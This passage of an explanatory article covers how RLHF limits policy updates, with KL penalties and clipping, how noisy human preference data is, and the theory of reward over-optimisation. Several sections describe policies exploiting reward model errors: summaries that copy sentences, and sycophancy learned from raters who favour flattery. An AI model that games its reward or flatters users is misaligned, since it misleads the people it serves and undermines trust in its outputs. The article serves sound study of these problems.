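# Why RLHF limits policy updates: noisy human feedback and the risk of over-optimisation

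## How RLHF turns human comparisons into changes in a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on goals that people can judge more easily than they can define. Most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even though hardly anyone can write a formula for a good one. RLHF therefore collects comparisons, trains one neural network to predict them, and uses that network's scores to train another. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement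 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers fine-tune on example answers, use RLHF for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and train separately on problems such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

Almost all RLHF training limits how much the model changes. The usual justification is that raters disagree with one another, change their minds and make mistakes, so a reward derived from their judgements will contain the same faults. RLHF normally uses a policy-gradient method, which without limits would push the model towards whatever scores highly, even where the score is wrong. The argument concludes that the model should change gradually and within bounds. But these are separate requirements, and people use "noise" for at least three different problems, so whether the argument holds depends on which limit and which problem one has in mind.

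### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps, and later recipes mostly elaborate on them. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI took GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it on roughly 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. This step produces the first *policy*, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF then changes this policy but keeps a frozen copy of the original, called the *reference policy*.

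The second step needs comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so raters can produce many comparisons with little work, although the information in comparisons from the same ranking overlaps heavily. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier asked raters to pick the best of four responses. In early experiments they had tried absolute scores, but people struggled to give fine-grained numbers consistently.

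A *reward model* turns these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

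Equal scores predict an even split of choices between two responses. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring response, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would not change them.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model currently scores response A higher than response B by 1. A rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, while a rater who picks B adds 1.31, and training on that second choice moves the scores closer together. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. The reward model can therefore accommodate disagreement by narrowing the gap, and with enough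 labels the gap reflects how the pool of raters would split. However, the gap would be the same whether all 100 raters were unsure and each had a 73% chance of picking A, or 73 firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B.

### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning comes last and needs no new human labels, only prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Training then subtracts a baseline, such as the average score, to get each response's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than expected. In its plain form, the policy gradient changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

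$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\sum_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), $A_t$ its advantage, $\alpha$ the learning rate, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ an average over the batch. Four responses that score 2, 1, 1 and 0 average 1, so their advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the best response, lowers the probability of those in the worst, and does not push the middle two either way.

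The formula doesn't account for why a response scored well. If the reward model overrates a response, the update reinforces it just as it would a good one, and later updates keep doing so for as long as the response scores above the average.

### The KL penalty

To stop the policy wandering off, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, as Lambert notes in his chapter on regularisation. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

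$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and after some training the policy gives yes 90%. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, which is one reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners talk about it as one.

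RLHF normally puts the trained policy first in the KL divergence. The divergence therefore grows a lot when the trained policy starts producing things the reference policy almost never produced, and fairly little when it drops things the reference often produced. In the two-answer case, raising an answer from 1% to 50% gives a divergence of 1.6 nats, while cutting one from 50% to 1% gives only 0.64. A policy can lose much of its variety while its divergence from the reference stays fairly small.

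The log ratios of the individual tokens add up over a whole response. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful continuations of 24 tokens, aiming for a divergence of 10 nats from the original model. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the trained model is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable as it was under the original, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

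With the penalty, training maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the average of the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ works as an exchange rate between score and distance. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1 across the original model's responses. For news summaries they set $\beta$ at 0.1, so that ten nats of movement cost as much as one standard deviation of reward, and for summaries of Reddit posts they used a much more permissive 0.03. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different distances. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let $\beta$ rise or fall by up to 2% at a time to hold the policy there.

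The objective has an exact solution, which is useful for seeing what $\beta$ does to errors. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ picks the higher-reward response in 73% of the cases where it produces either one. The same share of raters prefer that response. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds rise to 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the less popular response. Lowering $\beta$ amplifies errors in the reward in the same way. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 2.7, and overrating it by 0.5 multiplies them by almost 150.

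Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty, and protection against such mistakes was only one of them. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which favours varied responses. It also keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was part of the task itself, because raters judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. The effects on variety and coherence follow from the penalty's two terms. The first, $-\beta \log \pi$, averages to $\beta$ times the policy's entropy. The second, $+\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, rewards text that was probable under the original model and therefore usually makes sense.

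Of these reasons, only the one about validity concerns errors in the reward model. A reward model learns from the kinds of response that raters have seen. When the policy starts producing other kinds, the scores are extrapolations, even if the raters made no mistakes. Another way to deal with this is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some runs, retraining the reward model 19 times during training, and judged it important for summarisation but unnecessary for the simpler style tasks.

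One of the paper's set-ups removed human noise by replacing the raters with a simulated one. It always chose whichever text scored higher on a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews. According to the paper, optimising this score without a constraint would still produce incoherent text. The classifier measured how positive a passage was, and a passage can be very positive and make no sense.

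### Limits on each step and limits on the total

The KL penalty is a *distance limit*, which restrains how far the policy moves in total from the reference policy. Early stopping is a cruder distance limit that ends the run at a chosen divergence or when an independent check of quality stops improving. A *step limit* restrains how far one update moves the policy from the version that produced the current batch of responses. The best-known example is clipping, used in proximal policy optimization (PPO). Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability outside a band around its previous value. A low learning rate and few updates per batch also limit the step.

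A step limit does little to restrict the total change in a policy, because the permitted range moves with the policy. The sentiment runs of Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or nearly 2,000 batches. A common clipping setting allows a token's probability to change by 20% before the incentive to change it further disappears. Three batches that each raised it by 15% would give the factor of 1.5 per token that corresponds to ten nats, with more than 1,900 batches left. Conversely, a policy can stay within its permitted distance from the reference and still change sharply from one update to the next. The two limits overlap somewhat, since a fixed number of small steps also bounds the total change.

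Lambert calls the combination of clipping and the KL penalty "double regularization" and points out that clipping often has no effect. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the batch, and the two are identical at the first gradient step on that batch. Many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, so clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch, so clipping could take effect in their runs.

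Popular explanations often treat the two limits as one. Deep Learning Dispatch's *RLHF in Action* credits PPO with improving responses "without deviating too far from what it already knows", and attributes this to the cap on each update. IBM's *What is proximal policy optimization?* presents clipping as a less computationally demanding replacement for the KL calculation in an older algorithm, TRPO, while another IBM page describes PPO as using KL divergence. The two IBM accounts are compatible, but readers need to know that KL divergence has two uses to see why. TRPO used it to compare successive policies, and RLHF uses it to compare the current policy with the one training started from.

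### Three problems under the name of noise

*Sampling noise* arises because the gradient is estimated from a limited number of responses. The policy may produce an unusually good response to one prompt and a poor one to the next, and an unlucky mix in a batch pushes the parameters in a partly wrong direction, even if the reward is flawless. Since these errors differ from batch to batch, they tend to cancel over many small steps, or within one large batch. A big step on a small batch lets the errors in one sample change the policy a lot, and IBM warns that a single overly aggressive update can collapse learning altogether.

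*Random label error* comes from the raters, who get tired, misread things, and have to choose between responses that are almost equally good. Ziegler and colleagues reported significant disagreement even between people who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. More labels average this error out, but only until the developers freeze the reward model. Any random error left in its scores then stays the same at every update. A type of response that raters overrated by chance keeps its inflated score for the rest of the run, and smaller updates delay the model's shift towards it but don't prevent it.

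*Systematic error* is a consistent difference between what raters reward and what the developers want from them. More labels from the same raters do not remove it. In the summarisation runs of Ziegler and colleagues, models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred the results to human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Sentences copied from an article are usually true, and when Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. But they did not think accuracy could explain why raters ranked the copies so far above human writing. They attributed the preference to a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what raters were evaluating. Checking for copying is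 easy, so raters who mainly did that could work fast, and quality control failed to catch them.

Those runs used a KL penalty, but it did not prevent the copying. A tighter penalty might have reduced it. Still, the original model already copied some of the time, so much of the change could come from making an existing behaviour more frequent. A penalty on distance from the original model is smallest for that kind of change.

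Differences between people, and changes in their views over time, can count as either random or systematic error. If the raters are a fair sample of the users, their disagreements shrink the gaps between reward scores, and the reward model predicts the group's preferences correctly even when it is wrong about individuals. If the raters are not a fair sample, or if opinion shifts after the labelling ends, the error is systematic for users whose views the labels don't reflect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

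These distinctions matter because advocates of restraint link different limits to different errors. PromptLayer's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists stability among PPO's advantages and adds that it "matters in noisy reward settings", which links a step limit to noise in the reward. Ouyang and colleagues linked a distance limit to errors in the reward model. They added their KL penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which training pushes the *proxy reward* (the reward model's score) so far that the *true reward* (the quality the score stands for) stalls or falls.

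On the mechanics alone, limiting the policy's distance from the starting model looks like a better safeguard against reward model errors than taking small steps. Small steps help against sampling noise, which changes with every batch, but they offer no obvious protection against an error that stays in the reward model throughout the run. A distance limit could offer some, provided the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the kinds of responses it was trained on. The limit should help much less against a bias that raters already show towards the starting model's own responses. It therefore matters a good deal how much of the variation in real human feedback is random and how much is a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

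## Measurements of how much human feedback varies

Researchers have measured how often two raters agree, how often one rater repeats a choice, and how much a rating shifts when only the wording changes. Each measurement mixes mistakes with near-ties and real differences of opinion, so none is an error rate. Separating these sources of variation takes extra assumptions, and the same figure can imply a lot of error or none, depending on the assumptions.

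### Agreement between raters

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate that guessing would produce. Ziegler and colleagues collected choices among four options, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another in about 60% of cases, both on sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, but with the labelers they had hired in only 38% of cases on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

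Two raters who each picked at random from a pair of responses would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found about 73% agreement among the raters whose comparisons trained InstructGPT, and 77% in a second group whose comparisons were not used for training. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% agreement for an earlier summarisation project.

To compare agreement on four-way choices with agreement on pairs, one can subtract the chance rate $c$ from the agreement rate $A$ and divide by the largest possible gain over chance, which gives $(A-c)/(1-c)$.

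| Who agreed | Choice | Agreement | Chance | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, with one another | Best of four | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| The same researchers with hired labelers, sentiment | Best of four | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| The same researchers with hired labelers, summaries | Best of four | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| InstructGPT training raters | Pair | 73% | 50% | 46% |
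| InstructGPT second group | Pair | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| Summarisation figure cited by Shen and colleagues | Pair | 76% | 50% | 52% |

On this scale, the researchers' 60% and the InstructGPT raters' 73% are almost the same result. The hired labelers did much worse, but their task was also hard. The responses in a comparison usually came from the same model and were often similar, and Ziegler and colleagues saw the most disagreement on similar responses. The low agreement also made quality control difficult, because a careless labeler can produce the same record as a careful one choosing between responses of nearly equal quality.

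It is tempting to turn agreement into an error rate. Suppose every pair has one clearly better response, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 73% agreement means

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $e \approx 0.16$. Each rater would be wrong about one time in six. At 77% agreement the error rate would be 13%.

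But raters could also agree 73% of the time without making any mistakes. Suppose 46% of the pairs are clear-cut and the other 54% are exact ties that people settle at random. Raters then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which comes to 73%. Or suppose that on every pair, 84% of people firmly prefer one response and 16% firmly prefer the other. Agreement is then $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, which is also about 73%. Extra labels would show which response is better if the disagreement came from mistakes, and which one the majority prefers if it came from a firm split. They wouldn't help with exact ties, because neither response is better.

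*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. A noise rate for a whole dataset assumes that each pair has a correct label, but the paper points out that preference data usually have no correct labels.

### The same rater, asked again

Having the same person repeat a comparison measures variation that isn't due to differences between people. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total. They saw the same prompts and responses, but not their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 51 times (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

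The scale also had an "about the same" option, and moving to it counted as a change, so 32% is an upper limit on outright reversals. The sample is very small, which gives the 68% a margin of error of about eleven percentage points, and the true margin is larger because the same ten people made all the choices. The gap between the stronger and weaker preferences could be due to chance, though we would expect it if people are least consistent on close calls. The researchers took this gap seriously enough to test their reward model only on the "much better" judgements.

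If people match their own earlier choices only about 70% of the time, much of the disagreement between raters may not come from differences between them. Two people with identical but uncertain views would agree with each other no more often than each agrees with their past self. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but people's inconsistency with themselves makes it hard to attribute the disagreement between raters, who agree 73% of the time, mainly to conflicting values.

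Liu and colleagues offer one explanation for the inconsistency, a model in which a rater either considers a comparison carefully and chooses according to a real preference, or picks at random. On clear-cut pairs with no tie option, a rater who was careful 60% of the time would repeat 68% of their choices. A rater who was always careful could produce the same figure if many of the pairs were close. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring raters with self-consistency checks, but an employer could not tell from a low score alone whether the rater was inattentive or the pairs were close.

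People's answers also change with the form of the question, even within a single session. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models side by side, then rate the conversations out of 100 and rank them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance, so people's ratings and rankings favoured different models nearly a third of the time.

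There is weaker evidence that people's views change slowly over time. The 530 participants had all written short statements of how they wanted AI systems to behave for an earlier study in 2023. Kirk and colleagues showed them those statements two years later, after most of them had started using AI much more often. About 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Fewer than half chose to edit them, and the edits were mostly small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

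People may be more likely to agree with a statement when they see that it is in their own words, and they can stand by a general statement after changing their minds about particular answers. Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants to re-rate the responses they had rated in 2023, so their study does not show whether individual judgements drifted. Still, what people say they want from AI looked fairly stable over two years, while choices between particular responses were unstable over three days. On this evidence, short-term inconsistency is a bigger problem for reward models than a gradual shift in values.

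### Answers without a settled preference

A person can be inconsistent because they had no preference in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common in RLHF data and explain it with two ideas from behavioural science. A *non-attitude* is an answer given by someone who has no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative. The term comes from public opinion research in the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. A *constructed preference* is a judgement formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may be different next time. Unlike non-attitudes, constructed preferences contain some information about a person's values, because they show which considerations the person finds relevant.

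Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people scored responses from a range of language models, often on controversial topics. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, rather than comparing responses. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts. Neither dataset is typical of commercial RLHF, but both contain cases where the same person judged nearly the same thing twice.

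Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to find pairs of similar items. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

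The 56.4% figure probably greatly overstates how inconsistent raters are. It fits poorly with the overall rate of 20%, but is close to the 55% found in a robustness check of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix. That check appears to match pairs on the prompt alone. PRISM raters scored up to four responses to the same prompt, so many of those pairs would be different answers to one question, which raters are supposed to score differently. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats raters scored consistently, so the inconsistency rate for identical content can't be calculated.

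The PluriHarms figure needs a smaller correction. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them the two prompts differed enough to deserve different scores. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the score differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

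Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 exact repeats by hand. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences and 9% to confusion about the task, and judged one case to be a real but unsettled view. In the most extreme non-attitude, a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, which the researchers treated as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They acknowledge that the classification depends on their sense of what a person could plausibly care about. Some of the differences may also have arisen because raters scored by comparison. A rater could reasonably have given the same greeting different scores if it appeared beside better replies on one occasion and worse ones on another.

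They also tested how removing inconsistent raters affects majority judgements. For this they used a different measure, the variance of a rater's scores within one theme, such as child harm, divided by the variance in random groups of that rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores varied less within a theme than in random groups. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65.

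Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive, so the inconsistency does not cancel out. That may be partly right, but the measure could produce some of the correlation. Prompts within a theme ranged from mild to severe, so a rater who distinguished between them would have a higher ratio, and appear less consistent, than one who scored them all near 100.

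Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests the figure is 11%. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together, though only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Even 11% is a noticeable effect, although a small shift most easily changes the majority on borderline prompts. The paper leaves open whether filtering would give a better reward model.

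### Disagreement as legitimate plurality

Li and colleagues, who collected the PluriHarms ratings, instead treat disagreement as information about how people with different values see harm. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. However, demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues respond that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. But each person rated each prompt only once, so the data cannot show how much of the unexplained variance reflects values that the survey missed and how much comes from people who would answer differently a second time.

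Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a question can have more than one valid answer. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater who has to choose one must reject an answer that many Malaysians consider valid. They therefore let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses separately. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts at least two of the responses were each accepted by a majority.

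The 79% figure shows that participants were generous in accepting responses, but not that they judged from different cultural viewpoints. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Evidence of different cultural viewpoints has to come from the participants' written reasons, some of which do describe coherent local views. The study collected judgements but did not train a reward model on them.

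A reward model reflects how closely raters were split, whereas the simple majority rule in *Hidden Consensus* keeps only the winner. If raters split 55 to 45, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses scores only 0.2 apart. Optimising the score then magnifies this gap and reduces variety. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, two responses that were equally common at the start would end up at odds of more than 7 to 1. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the minority's preferred response. This is a reason to limit the policy's distance from the reference policy even if raters made no mistakes, although the reference policy's mix of answers may not match the population's mix of views.

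Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, make nearly the opposite assumption, that every comparison has a hidden true preference. Their method estimates both that preference and each rater's reliability from the pattern of votes. It then gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters split, so a 3–2 vote counts for less than a 5–0 vote. This makes sense if the two dissenters were tired or confused. But if they belong to a group with different values, the method will tend to classify that group as unreliable, because it infers reliability largely from agreement. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but a rater's reliability score still estimates how often the rater matches that preference.

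A dataset with one label per pair can't show which assumption is right. That requires asking the same people the same questions again to see whether a minority view is stable, and few RLHF datasets include such repeats.

### What averaging removes

Random errors should cancel out as labels accumulate, and Shen and colleagues tested how many of these errors reward models can tolerate. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the comparisons in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons, and at least 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that performance hardly suffers until 30–40% of the labels are wrong.

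Percentages of peak accuracy understate the damage a little, because guessing already gets 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 90% of it would mean 63%, a loss of about a third of its advantage over guessing. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, kept 79%, which would mean 55% with the same 70% peak. Still, for most combinations the damage was modest given how many labels were wrong.

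The reason is that random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, a response that people prefer with probability $p$ wins in the data with probability

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

When 30% of labels are flipped ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. The better response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip, so a reward model with enough data can still rank the pair correctly, though with a lower predicted probability. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

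Flipping 30% of labels shrinks the distance of $q$ from 50% to 0.4 times its original size. Estimating a close preference with the same precision would then require about $1/0.4^2$, or roughly six, times as many labels.

Lower confidence offers some protection because it shrinks the gaps between scores. At a fixed $\beta$, smaller gaps pull the policy less far from the reference, much as a stronger KL penalty would. But developers often rescale rewards to a standard size, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Rescaling widens the gaps again and enlarges any remaining random errors with them, which removes the protection.

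Real mistakes may also be less evenly spread than artificial ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of a flipped label depends on the pair of responses, since long or hard-to-read responses are harder to judge. Their training method therefore estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison. Uneven flips can distort the strength of a reward model's preferences even when it ranks every pair correctly. An 80% preference with a 30% flip rate appears in the data as 62%, while a 70% preference with a 5% flip rate appears as 68%, so the weaker preference looks stronger.

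Shen and colleagues did not train a policy on the reward model's scores. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on complete training runs in which 10% more flipped labels cut a model's win rate by as much as 30%. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise against. The evidence is even weaker when raters share a bias and the held-out labels come from the same raters, because a reward model that copies the bias scores higher on them.

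### What averaging leaves in place

Two of the prompt pairs in PluriHarms show the difference between random and shared variation. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Some raised their scores and others lowered them, and the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. On the nuclear reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. If the two reactor requests are as equivalent as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, the wording moved raters in the same direction, and adding more raters would measure the 15-point difference more precisely but not remove it.

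Even a small correlation between raters' errors puts a ceiling on what averaging can achieve. For $N$ raters whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than ten.

Kirk and colleagues found that participants shared a strong preference for longer responses. When participants saw one response from each of the four models, every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing a response by 1.57. Responses averaged roughly 260 to 360 characters, so a difference of 100 is large but not unusual. If 60% of people would choose response A over response B at equal length, making B 100 characters longer would reduce A's share to about 49%, and collecting more labels from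 the same people would give the same result.

Preferring longer answers is not always a mistake, since they may contain more useful information. The preference for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, is harder to defend. Participants gave more sycophantic conversations higher ratings even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for the length and specificity of the answers, and a model trained on such choices can learn to exploit them. Replacing human raters with AI would not obviously help. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, it favoured length and sycophancy about as much as people did.

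Raters can also share a bias because they share working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who label under sustained stress may start to reward different things, such as strong emotional validation. The effect of mood averages out like any other random error if raters' moods vary independently around a stable preference, but not if stress pushes most raters in the same direction for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing models, but do not measure the effect. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, with much less on people who compare responses.

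Agreement rates don't help find biases that raters share. Raters who all favour longer responses will agree with one another, and a company that keeps the raters who agree most with their colleagues may select for this preference.

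## Theory of optimising an uncertain reward: how far a policy can usefully move

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead, because optimisation favours the responses it overrates. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. The winner is probably better than average, but its score is probably also too high, since an error in a response's favour helps it win. Errors that average zero over all responses therefore average more than zero over the winners. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between tested alternatives, credits this result to Smith and Winkler, who introduced it in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

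### How much of a measured gain is real

Write the proxy reward as $U = V + Z$, where $V$ is the true reward and $Z$ is the error. If the two are independent and Gaussian, the expected true reward of a response with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(u - \mathbb{E}[U]\bigr)$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to describe how noise affects RLHF. The fraction is the share of the measured gain that is real, which is one half when quality and error have equal variance.

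If true reward and error each have a standard deviation of 1 in the earlier example of 100 responses, the winner's score will be about 3.5 above average and its true reward about 1.8 above average. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give a true reward about 2.5 above average. The score therefore overstates the winner's gain by a factor of two, but noise reduces the true gain by only 29%. Even if the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, so that only a tenth of the measured gain was real, the true gain would still be about a third of what a perfect reward model would give.

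The real share is the same at every score, so under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, though independent Gaussian noise makes the true gain smaller than the measured one. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall in their experiments, and concluded that something other than this kind of noise must have been involved.

A weakening correlation between proxy and goal doesn't prove a reversal either, because the goal can keep improving under heavy optimisation even as the correlation disappears. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this case "benign". Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

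### How much reward a given distance allows

Recall that the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. To see why, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Expanding the logarithm in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$,

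$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\beta - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is $\pi^*$.

The same equation limits how much reward any policy can gain. For a policy $K$ nats from the reference, it implies that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \beta K + \beta \log Z_\beta$. This holds for every positive $\beta$ and every reward, so we can apply it to the true reward even though training never sees it. If the true reward is Gaussian under the reference policy, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

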